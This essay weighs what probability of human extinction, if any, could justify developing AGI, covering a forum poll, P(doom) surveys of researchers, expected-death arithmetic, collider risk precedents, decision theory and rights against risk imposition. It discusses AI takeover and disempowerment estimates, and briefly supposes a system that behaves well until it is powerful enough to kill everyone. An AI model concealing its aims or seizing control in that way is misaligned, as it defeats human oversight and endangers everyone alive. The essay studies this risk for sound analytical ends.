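# What Probability of Human Extinction, If Any, Is Acceptable in Developing AGI?

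## What is being asked, and how the question arose

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Several companies are trying to build one, and some of the people working there believe it could cause human extinction, meaning the death of all humans. Forecasters can try to estimate how likely that is. Deciding how likely it would have to be before developing AGI became wrong also requires a judgement, which even a good forecast can't supply, about what risks some people may take with everyone's lives.

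### A poll and its 1%

In August 2025, Denkenberger began a series of polls on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. The first, *Polls on De/Accelerating AI*, was about how fast AI development should go. In the next, *Quick Polls on AI Timelines*, the median respondent expected AI to do the intellectual work of human experts by 2035. At the end of the year, Denkenberger turned to what forum members call P(doom), someone's probability that AI causes a catastrophe they count as doom, and finished with the question "At what P(doom) is it unacceptable to develop AGI?"

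The median answer was 1%, but this is weak evidence of what effective altruists think, let alone the public. Denkenberger reported that the last three questions drew only five to seven answers each, and with five answers the median is one person's choice. The voters also chose to take part, and they came from a readership that leans towards caution. Of 39 votes in the August poll, 13% were for never building AGI and only 5% were for speeding AI up, and then only in a safe American laboratory. The question and the argument it started are more useful than the answer.

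Denkenberger asked for the lowest probability that would be unacceptable. Asking for the highest acceptable probability would find the same boundary, called the "risk limit" here. If unacceptable risks begin at 1%, for example, acceptable ones run up to 1%. The risk limit is zero for someone who thinks no chance of killing everyone is tolerable, while one participant set it at 80%.

### What people count as doom

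The 80% seems less extreme given that most of the doom this participant had in mind was disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control of their future. The participant argued that an AGI that took over might still help to end poverty, ageing and factory farming, which would be worth something. In the same comment, the participant recommended pausing at AGI to reduce the risk before anyone built superintelligence, a system far more capable than people.

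Denkenberger had anticipated this ambiguity and opened the poll by asking members to mark the mildest scenario they would still call doom. The scale started with catastrophic suffering, followed by extinction. It then moved to an AGI that keeps about a thousand people alive in a space station forever, and ended with a world in which everyone gains but inequality grows. Of the 21 people who answered, about 80% did not count disempowerment as doom.

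The definition moves the numbers a good deal. Twelve people gave a probability for a catastrophe with mass loss of life, and their median was 15%. The median for disempowerment without mass loss of life was also 15%. On the majority's definition, then, P(doom) is 15%. Count disempowerment too and it becomes about 30%, though nobody has changed their mind about what will happen. (Medians from different handfuls of people do not strictly add up. Denkenberger adds them anyway, and speaks of a 70% chance of a good outcome.)

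The same problem affects risk limits. Suppose someone puts the probability of extinction at 0.5% and of bloodless disempowerment at 60%, and will accept a P(doom) of up to 1%. AGI may go ahead if doom means only extinction, but the risk is about sixty times the limit if doom includes disempowerment. A limit and an estimate can be compared only if they refer to the same event. "Mass loss of life" is a third event, since it may leave survivors.

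### The exchange beneath the poll

One commenter thought the question was confused. For all but extreme values, the commenter wrote, asking for a limit amounts to asking what percentage of the world's population one is willing to kill in expectation. In the commenter's view, a million people and a billion people are both monstrous answers, even though they would be far apart on Denkenberger's scale. Neither could be made up for by an end to work, space travel, immortality or any other benefit.

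"In expectation" here refers to expected deaths, the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the number of people it would kill. With 8.2 billion people alive, a million expected deaths corresponds to an extinction probability of about 0.012%, and a billion to about 12%. Neither death toll could actually occur, because either everyone dies from this cause or nobody does. The commenter nevertheless treated running the risk as equivalent to killing that many people, an assumption that needs separate testing.

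Denkenberger replied that anyone who calls a 0.01% risk of extinction monstrous because it means a million expected deaths should also consider what happens without AGI. Billions of people will die whom AGI might have saved, Denkenberger argued, even if all it did was end poverty. AGI might also prevent other catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic. Denkenberger asked whether the commenter thought that all the non-AI risks to human existence added up to less than 0.01% over the next century.

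This is reasoning by expected value, which is the average of the possible outcomes' values, each weighted by its probability. The lives AGI saves and the lives it takes go into the same sum, so a large enough gain can outweigh the loss. The commenter would presumably reply that some losses do not belong in such a sum. Better forecasts would not settle this disagreement, because it is about method.

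The commenter also objected that nobody may *unilaterally* decide to gamble with everyone's lives. Denkenberger responded to the word "unilaterally" by asking whether a United Nations vote would make the gamble acceptable, even at a 33% chance of doom, a figure taken from a paper on economic growth. If doom means extinction, that is 2.7 billion expected deaths. This extreme example separates an objection to how many people may die from an objection to who gets to choose, and a person can hold either one without the other.

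### How likely researchers think it is

A limit of 1% matters because some AI researchers put the risk of extinction well above that; it would hardly matter if everyone put the risk at one in a billion. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic with a warning that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on aligning AI systems with human values, publicly agreed and put the chance of extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. The newspaper's summary changed "within the next decade" to "this decade", which shortens Hubinger's horizon from ten years to three or four.

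Other researchers gave higher estimates, under different assumptions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the probability of extinction at about 50%, with no date attached. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. Because of that condition, his estimate cannot be ranked alongside Hubinger's. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave no number. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, which might or might not end in extinction.

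Plenty of people who know the field think these figures are absurd. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told reporters in CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) that the arguments are science fiction and help the laboratories recruit, which would mean the public figures are too high. Coxon, in posts reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), claimed that the fear is not a marketing stunt and that executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press, which would mean the figures are too low. But Coxon also conceded, as CityNews noted, that it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios in which AI ends humanity, which leaves a real gap in the case for any large number.

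Surveys at least reach beyond the people who post on X. AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its fourth round in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, gives the details. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading venues. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained in the analysis. The sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading companies, because those companies now publish less in such venues. Across three wordings of the question, 51% of respondents gave the worst outcomes a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave them at least 25%.

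Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe the previous survey round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Its wording, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", has become a standard. Several other groups have since answered that question or a similar one. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* covers people at an invitation-only summit on existential risk, who were asked about the period before 2100. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) covers an audience at Harvard. Kauk (2026) put the question to large language models in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*.

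| Who answered | When | Median | Mean | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 241 language models | November 2026 | 10% | 10.2% | Kauk |
| Harvard audience, before the event | Published March 2026 | 40–60% | 50.5% | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* |
| 59 AI safety leaders | February 2026 | 25% | 34% | *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | 10% | 18.3% | Portfolio |
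| AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | 5% | 16.2% | Kauk |

The answers depend heavily on who is asked. People who attend a public event on AI risk don't represent any wider group, and the Harvard researchers had also altered the question slightly. One critic of the summit survey complained that the organisers had invited people partly for agreeing with a particular cluster of ideas, and then polled them. Kauk found that the middle 90% of answers from the researchers surveyed in 2023 ran from 0% to 70%. The language models' answers clustered much more tightly, between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk does not take this for a consensus, because 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, which makes it plausible that the models are repeating an average of what people have written.

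None of the figures in the table is a probability of extinction alone, which can be much lower than the probability of an AI takeover or permanent disempowerment. One summit respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. In a discussion under *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, a commenter named Buck put the probability of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. Buck mostly agreed with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who guesses that a takeover leads to extinction within 300 years about a quarter of the time and kills, on average, half of the people now living. Multiplying these estimates gives a probability of extinction of about 9% and about 1.4 billion expected deaths. That is roughly twice 9% of the world's 8.2 billion people, because a takeover can kill billions and still leave survivors.

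The figures for the heads of laboratories are older. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Dario Amodei of Anthropic at 10–25% and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, at 10–30%, but warns that people on the list mean different things by "doom". It also lists the three researchers who shared a Turing Award for their work on deep learning: Yoshua Bengio at 20%, Geoffrey Hinton at 10–20%, and Yann LeCun below 0.01%.

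Most of these people have said what risk they expect but not what risk they would accept. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) is an exception. It reports a survey of American national security professionals, conducted with support from the Future of Life Institute, in which a majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for continuing to pursue global AI leadership. This does not yield a limit of the kind Denkenberger was after, because catastrophe is a wider category than extinction and leadership is only one of the things AGI might bring.

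The AI researchers seem more willing to continue development. Portfolio reports that 34% would be most optimistic with a slower pace over the next five years, 29% with the current pace and 34% with a faster one. Yet 51% had put the probability of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more. If mostly the same people answered both questions, at least one in six put that probability at 10% or more but did not prefer a slower pace. Either they think slowing down would not help, or their risk limit is well above the forum's 1%.

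### A fixed case

Because these estimates vary so widely, it helps to fix the probability and vary everything else. Suppose that building AGI carries a one-time 1% chance of killing all 8.2 billion people alive, which is 82 million expected deaths. The 1% does not include disempowerment. It is the forum's median limit and is lower than most of the estimates above, so anyone who rejects this gamble has all the more reason to reject a 10% one with the same benefits.

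What AGI would bring in the other 99% of cases is still open. Denkenberger listed some of what bears on it beside the poll question: how good the other futures would be, whether people now alive might live indefinitely, how much safer a pause could make AGI, and whether a pause might turn out to be permanent. To reach a verdict on the 1% case, a reader has to make these judgements, in this order:

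1. Whether 82 million expected deaths are as bad as 82 million deaths, and what the figure leaves out, such as the people who would never be born.
2. Whether people have a right against risk imposition, which means exposing them to a chance of harm whether or not the harm occurs. If that right is absolute, the inquiry stops here and the benefits do not matter.
3. How many people AGI would save from ageing, disease and poverty, and whether saving them can justify endangering everyone.
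4. What faster economic growth is worth, especially to people who are already rich.
5. How large the background risk is (the yearly chance of human extinction from causes other than AI) and whether AGI would lower it.
6. Who may accept the gamble on behalf of 8.2 billion people, if anyone may.
7. Where the risk limit should lie, and how anyone could establish that a real project stays below it when well-informed people disagree by a factor of two thousand.

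## Counting expected deaths, and what the count leaves out

A 1% risk of extinction means 82 million expected deaths, roughly the population of Germany. A 0.01% risk means 820,000. Expected deaths fall below one only when the risk is under about one in 8.2 billion, and nobody quoted in the AGI debate claims to know that it is that small.

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) considers a one-in-a-million chance that a new AI model kills everyone. He multiplies this by a population of roughly 8 billion to get 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. But he refuses to treat the figure as decisive, because multiplying a very small probability by a very large loss can lead to strange conclusions, and decision theorists still disagree about when it is legitimate. His doubt has much less force in the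 1% case, because 1% is not a very small probability and surgeons and insurers deal with risks of that size every day.

### What physicists once called safe

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to run a new particle collider, the RHIC. Some people feared that it might produce a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that would fuse with ordinary atomic nuclei, grow, and eventually consume the Earth. Two groups of physicists gave theoretical reasons for dismissing the idea, then looked for astronomical evidence against it. Cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years, yet the Moon has survived and astronomers do not see stars turning into strange matter. The physicists used these facts to calculate upper bounds on the probability of catastrophe over the collider's planned ten years of operation.

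Arnon Dar's group put its main bound at one in 50 million and called it "safe and stringent". Wit Busza's group reached several bounds, depending on how pessimistic its assumptions were, and at first described even one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error".

The physicist Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied the bounds by the six billion people then alive. A bound of one in 50 million allows up to 120 expected deaths. The weakest bound in the revised version of Busza's paper, one in 100,000, allows up to 60,000. By the same arithmetic, the one in 10,000 that had seemed comfortable allows up to 600,000.

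Kent then considered a collider that was certain to kill exactly 120 members of the public, through a radiation leak for example. He thought it clear that no government would authorise it. To apply this to the strangelet risk, he assumed that n deaths are at least n times as bad as one, and that a gamble is no better than the average of its outcomes. On these assumptions, a one-in-50-million chance of killing six billion people is at least as bad as the certain death of 120. Alvaro de Rujula, who led a panel on the question at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. Busza's group did withdraw its reassuring language after Kent's criticism, but declined to say what bound would be acceptable.

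Kent was careful to describe his 120 expected deaths as an upper bound. It was based on the largest risk that the evidence left open, and everything the physicists had observed was also consistent with a risk of zero. In the AGI debate, by contrast, Hubinger is estimating the risk itself when he says "above 10%". The 1% case assumes that the risk is 1%, so its 82 million expected deaths can't be discounted as an upper bound.

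Kent also compared the collider with an ordinary safety rule. British radiation regulators wanted a nuclear waste site to have less than a one in a million chance each year of an accident that might kill about five people. Applying the same standard to six billion deaths gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, and a 1% risk is ten trillion times higher. Kent conceded that this comparison ignores benefits, which might justify a risk but could never make it negligible. A limit designed for a waste site, where the alternative is a slightly better waste site, may not suit a technology that could save a great many lives.

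The physicist Arthur Compton seems to have been far more tolerant. In an interview published in 1959, he reportedly said that he would have stopped the first atomic bomb test if the chance of a global catastrophe had exceeded three in a million. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk of that size meant roughly 7,000 expected deaths. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem at Los Alamos, thought Compton had made up the number and that it greatly overstated the danger. Kent noted that it may still show how much risk Compton would accept in wartime.

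### One chance in a hundred, or one person in a hundred

Kent's argument moves from deaths that are certain to a small chance that everyone dies. We can test this step on the 1% case by comparing two ways AGI could be dangerous. In the *gamble*, which is the 1% case, AGI has a 1% chance of killing everyone and otherwise kills nobody. In the *toll*, it is certain to kill one person in a hundred, at random. Both involve 82 million expected deaths.

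In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Jones (2023) treats the risk of dying in a catastrophe and the risk of dying from anything else as equivalent. In his models of economic growth and extinction, a person's chance of surviving depends only on the sum of the two. He acknowledges that many people feel the two risks should not be symmetric, and that treating them differently could justify stricter limits on AI.

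Jones's reason is that everyone has a 1% chance of dying either way. This is an *ex ante* judgement, based on each person's prospects beforehand. An *ex post* judgement is based on what actually happens to people. The toll always kills 82 million, while the gamble kills either no one or all 8.2 billion. Even the ex ante prospects are equal only if the toll's victims are chosen at random. If the toll fell on the population of Germany, Germans would face certain death and everyone else would be safe.

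The symmetry also weakens once people care about anyone besides themselves. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) points out that people who aren't purely selfish can partly insure themselves against their own death by having children, which doesn't help against extinction. Someone who wants their family to carry on should therefore prefer the toll. But someone who mainly dreads bereavement has a reason to prefer the gamble. In a family of ten, the toll carries a 9.6% chance that at least one member dies, while the gamble carries a 1% chance that they all die, leaving nobody to mourn.

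The gamble will probably kill nobody, whereas a developer who accepts the toll knows that 82 million people will die. This difference seems to favour the gamble, but the toll need not make any particular person's death certain. Suppose that AGI exposed each person to a separate, independent 1% chance of death. The number of deaths would almost surely be within 30,000 of 82 million, although no individual faced more than a 1% risk. The gamble gives each person the same 1% risk, except that everyone lives or dies together. A developer who would refuse the toll but accept the gamble must therefore think that sharing a single risk makes the project more acceptable. That view isn't absurd, since a shared risk leaves a 99% chance that nobody dies, but it is odd to be reassured by the same feature that makes extinction possible.

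Intention makes less difference between the gamble and the toll than the forum commenter's phrase "willing to kill" suggests, because the developer doesn't want anyone to die in either case. The comparison would be unfair if someone had to pick out the toll's victims and shoot them, since that would be a massacre. When the deaths are an unwanted side effect in both cases, the developer is reckless in the gamble and closer to knowingly killing people in the toll. This difference may affect how much blame the developer deserves and whether the people exposed have a right to object, but it does not change how bad it would be for everyone to die.

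The biggest difference is that the toll leaves survivors. More than eight billion people could bury the dead, compensate their families, shut the project down, and have children. Jones's model doesn't reflect the importance of those births because it makes births proportional to population, so a 1% loss leaves every later generation 1% smaller. Total welfare across all generations then falls by 1%, the same as the expected loss from the gamble. Real populations can recover from a loss. If this one did, the toll would mostly harm its victims and the people close to them, while the gamble would still put the whole human future at a 1% risk. How much that matters depends on whether we should count people who do not exist yet.

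### What the count omits

Even among people alive now, counting deaths is a crude measure of loss, because a child and a ninety-year-old each add one to the total. If people have forty years left on average, 82 million expected deaths would mean about 3.3 billion expected years of life lost. A disease that killed 82 million people with ten years left each would take away only a quarter as many years. This will matter when comparing extinction with deaths from ageing, because ageing mostly kills people who have fewer years left.

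*The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of whether a court could stop a collider, measures the damage from extinction in years of life rather than deaths. Its formula multiplies the value of a year of human life by the world's population and by the number of years the Earth has left. Most of those years will come after everyone now alive has died, so the formula includes the lives of future generations.

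Future lives soon dominate the count. Kent assumed a population of ten billion, lives of a hundred years and another billion years on Earth, which gives 10¹⁷ future lives. Häggström quotes a lower estimate, 10¹⁶, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A 1% chance of losing 10¹⁶ lives is an expected loss of 100 trillion, about twelve thousand times the number of people alive today. When Kent added future lives to his comparison with the radiation rule, his limit fell from 10⁻¹⁵ a year to 10⁻²².

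These totals assume that humanity would otherwise last a billion years, and Kent called his version optimistic. If other dangers gave humanity an expected future of only a thousand years, his method would give 100 billion future lives, and the expected loss in the 1% case would be one billion. That is still twelve times the 82 million, but a hundred thousand times smaller than the loss calculated from Bostrom's figure.

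On a *person-affecting view*, the loss of future lives has no victims, because the only effects that count are those on people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. An *impersonal view* also counts people who might never be born, so preventing trillions of good lives can be terrible even if it wrongs nobody in particular. Kent thought that extinction would be a loss both to the missing generations and to people now, who would be deprived of successors, but he admitted that both ideas raise difficulties. Häggström has some sympathy for counting future lives but has come to regard it as a detour. He argues that people who fear that AI could kill them and their families by 2030 do not need an argument about a million years from now.

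A thought experiment separates the deaths from whatever else is bad about extinction. World A has eleven billion people and World B has ten billion. The same catastrophe kills ten billion people in each, leaving one billion survivors in World A and driving humanity extinct in World B. Anyone who measures catastrophes by the number of deaths must judge the two equally bad.

Some philosophers accept this. They think extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths involved in dying out, so they would see no tragedy if everyone freely decided not to have children. Other philosophers think World B is far worse, because it has also lost every future life, along with science, art and any hope of finishing what earlier generations began. Derek Parfit held that the difference between killing 99% of people and killing everyone is much greater than the difference between peace and killing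 99%. Kent asked his readers a similar question and doubted that anyone knew how most people would answer.

The comparison between the two worlds depends partly on how the catastrophe unfolds. The billion survivors in World A may spend their lives grieving in the ruins, which could make World A worse than World B for someone who counts only suffering and early death. But people in World B might die knowing that everything they cared about was ending with them, an anguish that other disasters do not usually cause. An AGI that killed everyone instantly and without warning would cause neither this grief nor this anguish.

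AGI adds a complication because it might outlive the people it killed. Some philosophers who care mainly about the far future would count AI successors as part of humanity if their lives mattered morally as much as ours. These philosophers would think less had been lost if such successors survived than if the world were left empty, though the count would be 82 million expected deaths in both cases.

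### Tiny probabilities and vast losses

Counting future lives raises Häggström's worry about multiplication again. Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that if there is any chance that God exists, an infinite reward in heaven makes belief the better bet, whatever a believer gives up on Earth. Very large finite numbers create nearly the same problem. Häggström imagines an AI model with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of ending civilisation, which he thinks is lower than the chance that crossing a street sets off a global catastrophe. (A wrong turn in Sarajevo helped start the First World War.) Yet some estimates of how many people could live if humanity colonised space are so large that even a 10⁻³⁰ risk means trillions of lives lost in expectation, and anyone who took such calculations literally would have to avoid crossing the street.

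Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, uses "fanaticism" for the view that, however bad an outcome is, a tiny chance of some sufficiently extreme disaster is worse. The alternatives to fanaticism also have problems. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, ask the reader to imagine being on their deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years, with a 99.9% chance that it works. That seems a good trade. He then offers a hundred years at 99.9% of the previous chance, and keeps offering ten times as many years on the same terms. After 50,000 trades, the ticket promises an unimaginably long life but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

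Each trade looked sensible, but together they lead to almost certain death. According to Beckstead and Thomas, any theory of risky choices has one of three awkward implications. A *reckless* theory recommends giving up a sure thing, however good, for a minuscule chance of something enormously better. A *timid* theory permits turning down a gain of any size to avoid a tiny increase in risk. On a theory that is neither, one option can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third.

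Francis's *Summary*, a plain-language account of the paper, gives everyday examples of timidity and recklessness. It would be timid to run out of toilet paper because a car might kill you on the way to the shops, and reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark for a party because your lottery ticket might win tomorrow. Similar attitudes appear in the debate about AGI. In this sense, it is timid to refuse AGI, whatever it offers, because it makes extinction very slightly more likely, and reckless to risk everyone alive for a one-in-a-trillion chance of filling the galaxy with happy people. Most people would like to avoid both attitudes, but the paradox shows that this is harder than it seems.

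One option is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. People may already do so. *The Black Hole Case* describes a proposal by the American judge Richard Posner to value each life at $50,000, rather than the more usual $5 million, when calculating the cost of a collider disaster. Posner reasoned that the compensation people demand for bearing a risk seems to fall faster than the risk itself, perhaps reaching zero for the tiniest risks. This is a plausible description of behaviour, but using it to decide what is acceptable would allow a laboratory to divide a 1% risk into ten thousand steps of about one in a million each and ignore them all.

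*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), a reply to Beckstead and Thomas, suggests that when a formal theory gives absurd results because the values are huge, people can set it aside for those cases, as they managed without it for most of history. This is sensible advice for a probability of 10⁻³⁰, but it doesn't help much with one in a million, where it is unclear whether the theory has broken down or is correct that 8,000 expected deaths is a lot.

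None of this is a reason to dismiss the 82 million expected deaths, because that figure is based on a probability of ordinary size and on people who already exist. Pascal's problem arises when someone adds 10¹⁶ future lives, or when a developer claims to have reduced the risk to one in a billion and asks whether that is low enough.

### Giving the worst case extra weight

*Exceeding Expectations* (2018) points out that a person can take probabilities seriously without ranking options by expected deaths alone. The standard axioms of rational choice require people to maximise the average of *some* measure of value, but that measure need not be proportional to the number of lives saved. Someone who cares enough about avoiding the largest losses could accept more expected deaths in exchange for a smaller chance of a catastrophe without breaking any of the axioms.

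The philosopher Lara Buchak goes further and changes how probabilities enter the calculation. In her theory, a risk-averse person starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds the possible improvements, giving each one less weight than its probability. Suppose extinction is worth 0 and a world without AGI is worth 1. Ordinary averaging gives a 99% chance of success a weight of 0.99, so a 1% risk of extinction is worth taking if success would make the world about 1.01% better. A risk-averse person might square the probability, which reduces the weight to about 0.98 and raises the required improvement to about 2.03%.

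Squaring therefore roughly doubles the benefit that AGI has to bring, because it treats the 82 million expected deaths as if they were 163 million. It also makes the gamble worse than the toll, when the two were otherwise equal. If we leave benefits aside and value the world by the number of people in it, the toll is worth 0.99, because it is certain to spare 99% of them, while the gamble is worth only 0.98. With this weighting, the people who told Jones that the two are not symmetric are right. Still, the change is small compared with the disagreement over future generations, since counting them can multiply the loss by more than a million. Buchak's theory permits much stronger aversion to risk, but anyone who relies on it to reject AGI needs a reason for choosing one weighting over another.

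Some people seem to put infinite weight on the worst case. *Risk Aversion and Catastrophic Risks* (2016) reports experiments from 1998 and 2009 in which researchers asked subjects whether they would take a pill for a reward, if it came from a stack containing one deadly pill. Some refused however large the stack was. Expected utility maximisation can't explain this if the reward is worth something. As the stack grows, the value of accepting approaches the value of being alive with the reward, which is better than being alive without it, so at some point the subject should accept.

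The refusals resemble the view that the risk limit for AGI is zero. They show that averaging doesn't describe how some people think about catastrophe. But the subjects gave up nothing by refusing an imaginary pill, and they presumably travel by car to places they don't strictly need to go. They may have objected to trading their lives for money rather than to the size of the risk. Somebody who wants a risk limit of zero needs a similar objection to the trade itself, because consistently refusing every chance of death would also rule out those car trips.

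### Stakes that cannot be won back

A popular argument against gambling with extinction uses a betting rule called the Kelly criterion. Suppose you start with $1,000 and bet on coin flips that you can call correctly 75% of the time. A correct call doubles your stake and a wrong one loses it, so each dollar you bet becomes $1.50 on average. Betting everything every time gives the highest average result, almost $7,600 after five flips, but it also has a 76% chance of leaving you with nothing. The average is high only because you have $32,000 in the remaining 24% of cases.

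The Kelly criterion recommends betting half of your money each time. This maximises the long-run growth rate of your wealth and always leaves you something to bet with. By analogy, a civilisation should make many bets on science and technology, because such bets have usually succeeded and it can recover from the failures. Developing a technology that could kill everyone is like betting all your money at once, which no record of past success justifies.

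Survivors of the toll could learn from their mistake, but extinction would leave nobody to learn, a difference that the analogy captures and expected deaths miss. The analogy is too strict, though, as a rule for choosing a risk limit. The Kelly criterion maximises the average logarithm of wealth, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so it forbids any chance of losing everything, even the 10⁻³⁰ chance that Häggström would ignore. The criterion's appeal also depends on there being a long series of bets. Betting everything again and again leads almost surely to ruin, whereas the 1% case is a single bet with a 99% chance of success. The analogy becomes much stronger if each new AI system brings another 1% risk.

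Some of its critics also draw the opposite conclusion from it. Kelly bettors keep betting, but with smaller stakes, so perhaps AI developers should build slightly more capable systems and see how they go before continuing. This is reasonable as long as a failure at each step would leave people alive to notice it. But if a system behaved well until it was powerful enough to kill everyone, the early successes would give false reassurance and the last step would still risk everyone's lives.

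### Putting the number to use

Expected deaths are most informative for comparing versions of the same project. If an extra safety measure reduced the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.9%, it would prevent 8.2 million expected deaths. Nobody could identify anyone it had saved, and a company under pressure to release might well consider a tenth of a percentage point negligible. The comparison hardly depends on the disputes about future generations, because a lower chance of extinction protects them too.

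That agreement disappears when one option leaves survivors. Suppose a company can build AGI in one of two ways. The first has a 1% chance of killing everyone, which is 82 million expected deaths. The second has a 2% chance of killing 60% of people and no chance of killing the rest, which is about 98 million. Someone who counts only deaths should choose the first, but someone who thinks extinction destroys trillions of future lives should choose the second, even though it is more dangerous for every person now alive. A company that publishes only the expected deaths takes a side in this dispute, perhaps without realising it.

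The number can also make a guess look like a measurement. Suppose an official thinks there is a 90% chance that the optimists are right and AGI carries a 0.01% risk of extinction, and a 10% chance that the pessimists are right and the risk is 10%. The weighted average is a risk of about 1%, or nearly 83 million expected deaths. More than 99% of those deaths come from the pessimists' estimate. If the official lowered the chance that the pessimists are right to 5%, the total would fall to about 42 million, even though the technology had not changed. It would be more useful here to find out whether the pessimists are right than to argue whether 83 million is too many.

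## Checking whether rights forbid the risk whatever the benefit

Suppose that AGI would save ten lives for every expected death. By an expected-value calculation it would be an excellent bet. Some people would still refuse, because they think nobody may endanger a person's life without permission in order to benefit others, or even to benefit that same person. The forum commenter who found a million expected deaths monstrous may have had something like this in mind. In steps, the argument runs:

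1. Developing AGI exposes everyone alive to a chance of being killed.
2. Each person has a claim against anyone who would expose them to such a chance.
3. Benefits to other people do not cancel this claim, and neither do benefits to the person exposed.
4. So developing AGI is wrong if the chance of killing everyone is more than trivial.

Medicine offers examples of the third premise. A surgeon may not take one patient's kidneys to save two others. A surgeon also may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, however much the operation would help.

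Häggström imagines you in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to open for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. You decline, of course. Häggström thinks a company releasing a dangerous AI model has even more reason to hold back, because it does not know the probability of disaster, it endangers eight billion people instead of four, and it has asked almost none of them.

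The taxi case is convincing partly because the benefit is so small. For a passenger with forty years left, a 1% chance of death shortens life by about five months on average, and nobody would trade five months for five minutes. The jump is therefore wrong on expected value as well as prohibited. Suppose instead that one passenger is having a heart attack, and that reaching hospital five minutes sooner would raise his chance of survival by twenty percentage points. The jump would save about 0.2 lives on average and lose about 0.04. If the other passengers beg the driver not to try it, the jump is still prohibited, even though it has the higher expected value. People will disagree much more about this case, and AGI resembles it if its supporters are right about what it could cure.

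### What a risk does to people it never harms

In the 1% case there is a 99% chance that AGI kills nobody, and it is not obvious what complaint anyone would then have. Rowe's *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* describes Beth, who drives home drunk and narrowly misses Adam, a pedestrian who never notices her. On several plausible accounts Beth wrongs Adam, but it is harder to say whether she also harms him. The legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues that a risk takes away a safe option even if nothing goes wrong, and so reduces a person's freedom to shape their own life. Someone living beside a chemical plant can regain the safe option by moving house, but nobody can move away from a technology that endangers the whole planet.

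Robert Nozick, a philosopher who defended strong individual rights, explained the wrong partly by the fear it causes. His book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* opens by claiming that there are things no person or group may do to individuals without violating their rights, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* calls a "famously bold claim". Nozick then asked why people shouldn't be free to injure others as long as they pay full compensation. Suppose a stranger says he may break your arm next month and will give you $2,000 if he does. You would spend the month jumping at noises, even if you thought $2,000 was fair compensation for a broken arm. Everyone else who might be attacked would be afraid too, and those who escaped injury would get no compensation for their fear.

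Nozick did allow some acts without prior consent, if consent is impossible or very hard to obtain, the act does not arouse this kind of fear, and the agent pays compensation afterwards. Obtaining consent from 8.2 billion people would certainly be very hard. But extinction would leave nobody to pay or receive compensation, and the prospect already frightens people. Nozick noted that a low enough probability might dispel the fear. Keeping the risk secret would not, because people who know that they live under a system that permits secret dangers have reason to be afraid anyway.

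A developer could pay in advance instead. If we value each life at $5 million, the developer would owe each person $50,000 for a 1% risk, or $410 trillion in total, which is more than three times the world's annual output. People in poor countries might accept less. Endörfer thinks compensation is likely to be very important in any compromise between banning beneficial but risky activities and allowing them. Such a compromise normally relies on paying victims after an accident, which would be impossible after extinction.

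Madeleine Hayenhjelm, in *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, proposes that it is wrong to impose a risk of more harm than people could realistically repair. Extinction plainly fails this test. A fatal road accident also fails it if repair means restoring the victim, so anyone who wants to permit driving has to ask whether society, rather than the victim, can recover.

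### Why the right cannot cover every risk

If people had an absolute right against any risk of death, almost every ordinary activity would be wrong, because driving to work might kill a pedestrian and turning on a gas stove might blow up the neighbours. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses it against people who object to AGI on grounds of rights. He writes that we endanger others whenever we drive or pass on the flu, and that someone playing outside could catch a disease that wipes out humanity. If we accept these risks, the dispute over AGI becomes one about the size of the risk.

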